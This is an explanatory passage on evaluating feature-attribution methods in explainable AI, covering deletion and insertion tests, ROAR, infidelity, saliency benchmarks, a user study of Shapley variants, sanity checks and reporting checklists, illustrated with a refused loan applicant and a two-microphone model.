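When methods disagree, researchers often turn to tests of faithfulness. One of the most common for images is the deletion test:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a reference value, such as a black pixel, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original features remain.
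4. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the output for the predicted class falls quickly and the area is small. An insertion test instead starts from a reference, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restores the features in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly and gives a large area.

Both tests require a reference, and the choice of reference can determine which explanation performs better. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's features rank in the order credit history, debt, income. Compared with a barely approved applicant, the order is income, debt, credit history. The table shows the applicant's score as we replace one feature after another. Since we are explaining a low score, the better ranking is the one that raises the score faster.

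| Replacement values | Ranking | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | History, debt, income | 30 | 42 | 52 | 52 |
| Average applicant | Income, debt, history | 30 | 30 | 40 | 52 |
| Barely approved applicant | History, debt, income | 30 | 30 | 32 | 52 |
| Barely approved applicant | Income, debt, history | 30 | 50 | 52 | 52 |

Each ranking scores best when the test uses the same reference that the explanation used. A benchmark that fixes one set of replacement values therefore favours methods that use similar values, as we saw with circuits.

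Deletion and insertion can also favour different features even when they use the same reference. If a match and lightning are both present and either is enough to start a forest fire, removing the match doesn't prevent the fire, but adding it to a forest with neither starts one. A deletion test therefore begins by measuring which features the output needs, and an insertion test by measuring which are enough to produce it.

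Critics of these tests point out that a picture full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the highest-ranked features from the training data and training a new model. The ranking passes if accuracy falls more than it does after removing random features. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random under ROAR, and the order of the methods varied by dataset.

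Retraining avoids the strange inputs but also changes what the test measures. Suppose again that the data contain two copies of each applicant's income and the model uses only the first. If we remove the first copy and retrain, the new model can use the second with no loss of accuracy. The first copy would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original model relied on it completely. ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features, which matters for deciding what data to collect but may not matter to someone investigating the original model.

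### Metrics that measure error and stability

Some metrics use the scores to predict how the output will change. For an input x, a vector of scores φ and a random change I, the metric called infidelity is

infidelity = E[ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The first term is the change the scores predict, and the second is the actual change. The metric averages the squared difference between them, so lower is better.

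Anyone using this metric has to choose the changes. Consider again the model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the feature is 2. If every I is 0.1, the output never changes, so the best score is 0. If every I is 2, the feature drops to 0 and the output falls by 1, so the best score is 1/2. Sarpong and Commey give a general formula for the scores that minimise infidelity. It depends on the distribution of I, so choosing that distribution also determines which scores are best.

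Stability metrics measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. *XAI-Units* (2025) distinguishes max-sensitivity, a stability metric that tests robustness, from infidelity, which tests faithfulness. The distinction matters because a method that gave every feature the same score for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative. If the model's behaviour changes suddenly between similar inputs, a faithful explanation may have to change too.

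Given these differences, we should expect metrics to rank methods differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that did best on one metric often did worst on another. They recommend reporting several metrics, which is better than reporting only the most flattering one, but averaging them would combine answers to different questions.

### Is the noise recording relevant?

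The earlier example of two microphones shows how benchmarks can disagree about a model that everyone understands. If z is the voice and n is the traffic noise, the microphones record x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂ = z. Researchers call a feature like x₂ a suppressor because it helps the model despite being unrelated to the target.

Suppose that z and n vary independently in the same way, with an average of 0. At one moment, z is 1 and n is 2, so the recordings are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Whether x₂ is relevant depends on what we mean:

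| Question about x₂ | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it carry information about the voice by itself? | No |
| What happens to the output if x₂ rises by 1? | It falls by 1 |
| What does x₂ contribute, compared with 0 on both recordings? | −2, while x₁ contributes 3 |
| What is its conditional Shapley value? | −0.25, while x₁ gets 1.25 |
| Would a new model trained without x₂ be less accurate? | Yes |

Even the conditional Shapley value of x₂, which reflects correlations in the data, isn't zero. Learning x₂ first gives no information about the voice, so the expected output stays at 0. Learning x₁ first raises it to 1.5, because on average half of the recording is voice. Learning x₂ then shows that more than half of this particular recording was noise, which lowers the expected output to 1. The contributions of x₂ in the two orders are therefore 0 and −0.5, and its Shapley value is their average,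 −0.25.

A benchmark could count a feature as relevant only if it is statistically associated with the target. Any method that gave x₂ a score other than 0 would then lose points. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises several methods on these grounds. By contrast, under Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' one-step rule, x₂ is relevant, so a score of 0 would be an error.

Each definition guards against a different mistake. A large score for x₂ could lead someone to search that recording for the voice, while a score of 0 could lead an engineer to unplug the second microphone. Either benchmark can show that a method is unsuitable for a particular purpose, but not that it is wrong in general.

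### A benchmark with four questions

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around the idea that users ask different questions. They classify questions about images by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame concerns the foil, not the reference input, and distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Questions that differ in granularity include "Why husky?" and "Why dog?"

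They propose four metrics that measure how the model's probabilities change when they black out the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%.

| Metric | Question | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why one class and not another? | A larger gap in favour of the other class |
| CGC | Why this class and not others in its group? | A fall for the class and a rise for the others |
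| PGS | Why this group? | A fall for the group's classes |
| CGS | Why this group and not another? | A fall for one group and a rise for the other |

They tested four image models on three datasets. They counted ten explanation methods, five for each of two types of network, but Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) is on both lists. IIA extends Integrated Gradients by also integrating over the network's inner layers. The table shows only the results for ResNet-50 on the VOC dataset. It also includes the deletion test and CDROP, an older contrastive metric. Higher scores are better except on the deletion test.

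| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Deletion | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.45 | 5.23 | 46.48 | 36.35 | 11.35 | 7.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.79 | 4.65 | 42.14 | 32.97 | 14.62 | 8.08 |
| Score-CAM | 22.16 | 4.39 | 40.12 | 32.03 | 14.45 | 8.32 |
| SHAP | 16.38 | 3.41 | 32.27 | 27.00 | 20.12 | 5.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.76 | 2.79 | 27.59 | 23.22 | 18.33 | 7.50 |

IIA came first on all four new metrics for every model and dataset, so the same method did best whichever question was asked. This is evidence against the idea that each question needs its own method. But it doesn't show that the same pixels answer every question, because Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to each question before testing it. To explain why the model chose one class and not another, for example, they attributed the difference between the two classes' scores.

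The four metrics are also similar, since they all remove pixels in the same way and measure probabilities. Elisha and colleagues report similar trends with blurring and random noise instead of black pixels, which makes the result more convincing. But three of the paper's four authors also helped develop IIA, so an independent test would be valuable.

Elisha and colleagues applied CDROP to only one of the two types of network, and IIA came third on it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also swapped places between the new metrics and the older ones. Elisha and colleagues treat IIA's third place as a sign that CDROP is flawed, because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. This argument is weak, since a metric should be able to show that a convincing map is unfaithful. Their stronger objections are that CDROP shares the weaknesses of an earlier metric, which multiplies probabilities and works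 badly when few pixels in a map have a score of zero.

They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than individual classes, because scores are higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC. But the four formulas measure different quantities. Probabilities sum to 1, so the average fall across a group of five classes can't exceed 0.2, while the fall for a single class can be close to 1. The scores are therefore useful for ranking methods on one metric, but not for judging whether one question is easier than another.

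They also make a choice in adapting methods to groups, which is to add the scores of all the classes in a group. Adding the animal classifier's logits gives (6, 1, 0) for muzzle, blue eyes and pointed ears when the question is "dog rather than cat", whereas averaging the two dog logits gave (3, 0, −1). Adding logits gives larger groups more weight, so people who design benchmarks for questions about groups should state how they combine the classes.

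### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

In an April 2026 study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of eight versions of the Shapley value reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but some made people more confident. They also tested whether standard metrics could predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident using.

The version with a reference of zero did best on the deletion test, and the one that limited the reference group to cases with particular outputs did best on the insertion test. But participants had found both unclear, and the version they found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores.

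Across individual cases, none of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated its scores on fewer features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. However, the screen always showed only the four highest-scoring features, so participants couldn't see how the remaining scores were distributed. The result may not apply to choosing between a short list and a long one.

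Estimation error may also have affected some comparisons. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly. They describe the estimates as highly accurate, and for some versions the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 90% of the time. But the match rate was only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for a version based on counterfactual cases. These two versions increased confidence the most, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the definitions and how much from the errors.

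The study gives good reasons not to replace tests of explanations on people with deletion scores. It doesn't show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness, because an explanation can help users without being faithful at all, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights did. A faithful explanation can also fail to help someone who wanted a different comparison.

### Tests that don't need a shared question

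Some tests can reveal a faulty method even if nobody agrees on the foil or reference. One is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. If one network calculates 3M directly and another calculates M + M + M, any question about how the output depends on the muzzle has the same answer for both. According to Sarpong and Commey, gradients, exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients pass this test, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes only under certain conditions. The test doesn't apply to explanations of a network's internal components, because those should differ when the components do.

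Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. The scores should change substantially, since the model no longer computes what it did before. A method that traced the outlines of objects in a photograph would fail, even if its maps looked sensible. Sarpong and Commey report that two early methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. A related test trains the model on shuffled labels and checks whether the scores change.

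These tests are useful mainly for ruling methods out. Passing them proves little, because a method that used the model's weights to generate random scores would also produce different scores when the weights changed. The results can also depend on the software, the network and the data.

We can measure estimation error even when methods have different targets, by comparing each method's scores with a more precise calculation of its own target. For Integrated Gradients, we can also check whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. If they don't, the calculation probably used too few steps along the path. This check is less useful for KernelSHAP, which forces its scores to add up even when the individual scores are wrong. Repeating a calculation with the same random seed can also hide the error, because it may produce the same inaccurate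 scores every time.

### Reporting the question

The checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 would expose many of these problems. It has ten items:

- Three specify the question: the model and the output to explain, the features, and the reference.
- Four specify the method: the value function, the path or sampling design, the axioms it satisfies, and the approximation error and random seeds.
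- Three specify the evidence: the result of a randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

A reader with this information could usually tell whether two explanations differ because they address different questions, use different allocation rules or contain errors. The checklist is short enough to use, and each of Sarpong and Commey's two example reports fits in a paragraph.

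It has two gaps. It doesn't list the foil separately, so a report could correctly say that it explains the husky logit without warning that this doesn't explain why the model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". It also doesn't require the faithfulness metric to match the question. In one of the examples, SHAP compares a loan applicant with 1,000 people from the training data, but the report measures infidelity using small random changes to the applicant's data. If the model is based on decision trees, such small changes may hardly affect its output, and then attributing zero to every feature would score well. The item on faithfulness should also require the report to state which changes the metric used and why they suit the question.

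A checklist for researchers is also of limited use to a refused applicant. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, proposes keeping a record in which several legitimate questions about the same decision each have a labelled answer. The record would leave any differences between the answers visible instead of merging them into one verdict. For the refused loan, it might look like this:

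| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did I score lower than the average applicant? | Credit history (−12) and debt (−10) |
| Why did I score lower than someone who barely passed? | Income (−20) and debt (−2) |
| How much more income would I have needed? | $22,000 |

This is better than giving the applicant one unlabelled ranking or asking them to choose between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It also lets a regulator and a developer use the same record without first agreeing on what the explanation is for.

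But someone still has to decide which questions to include. A lender could fill the record with convenient comparisons and leave out the one that would reveal discrimination. Letting applicants and auditors add their own questions would reduce this risk but make the record longer. If an answer divides a joint effect, the label should also give the allocation rule, or the record should show the joint effect undivided.
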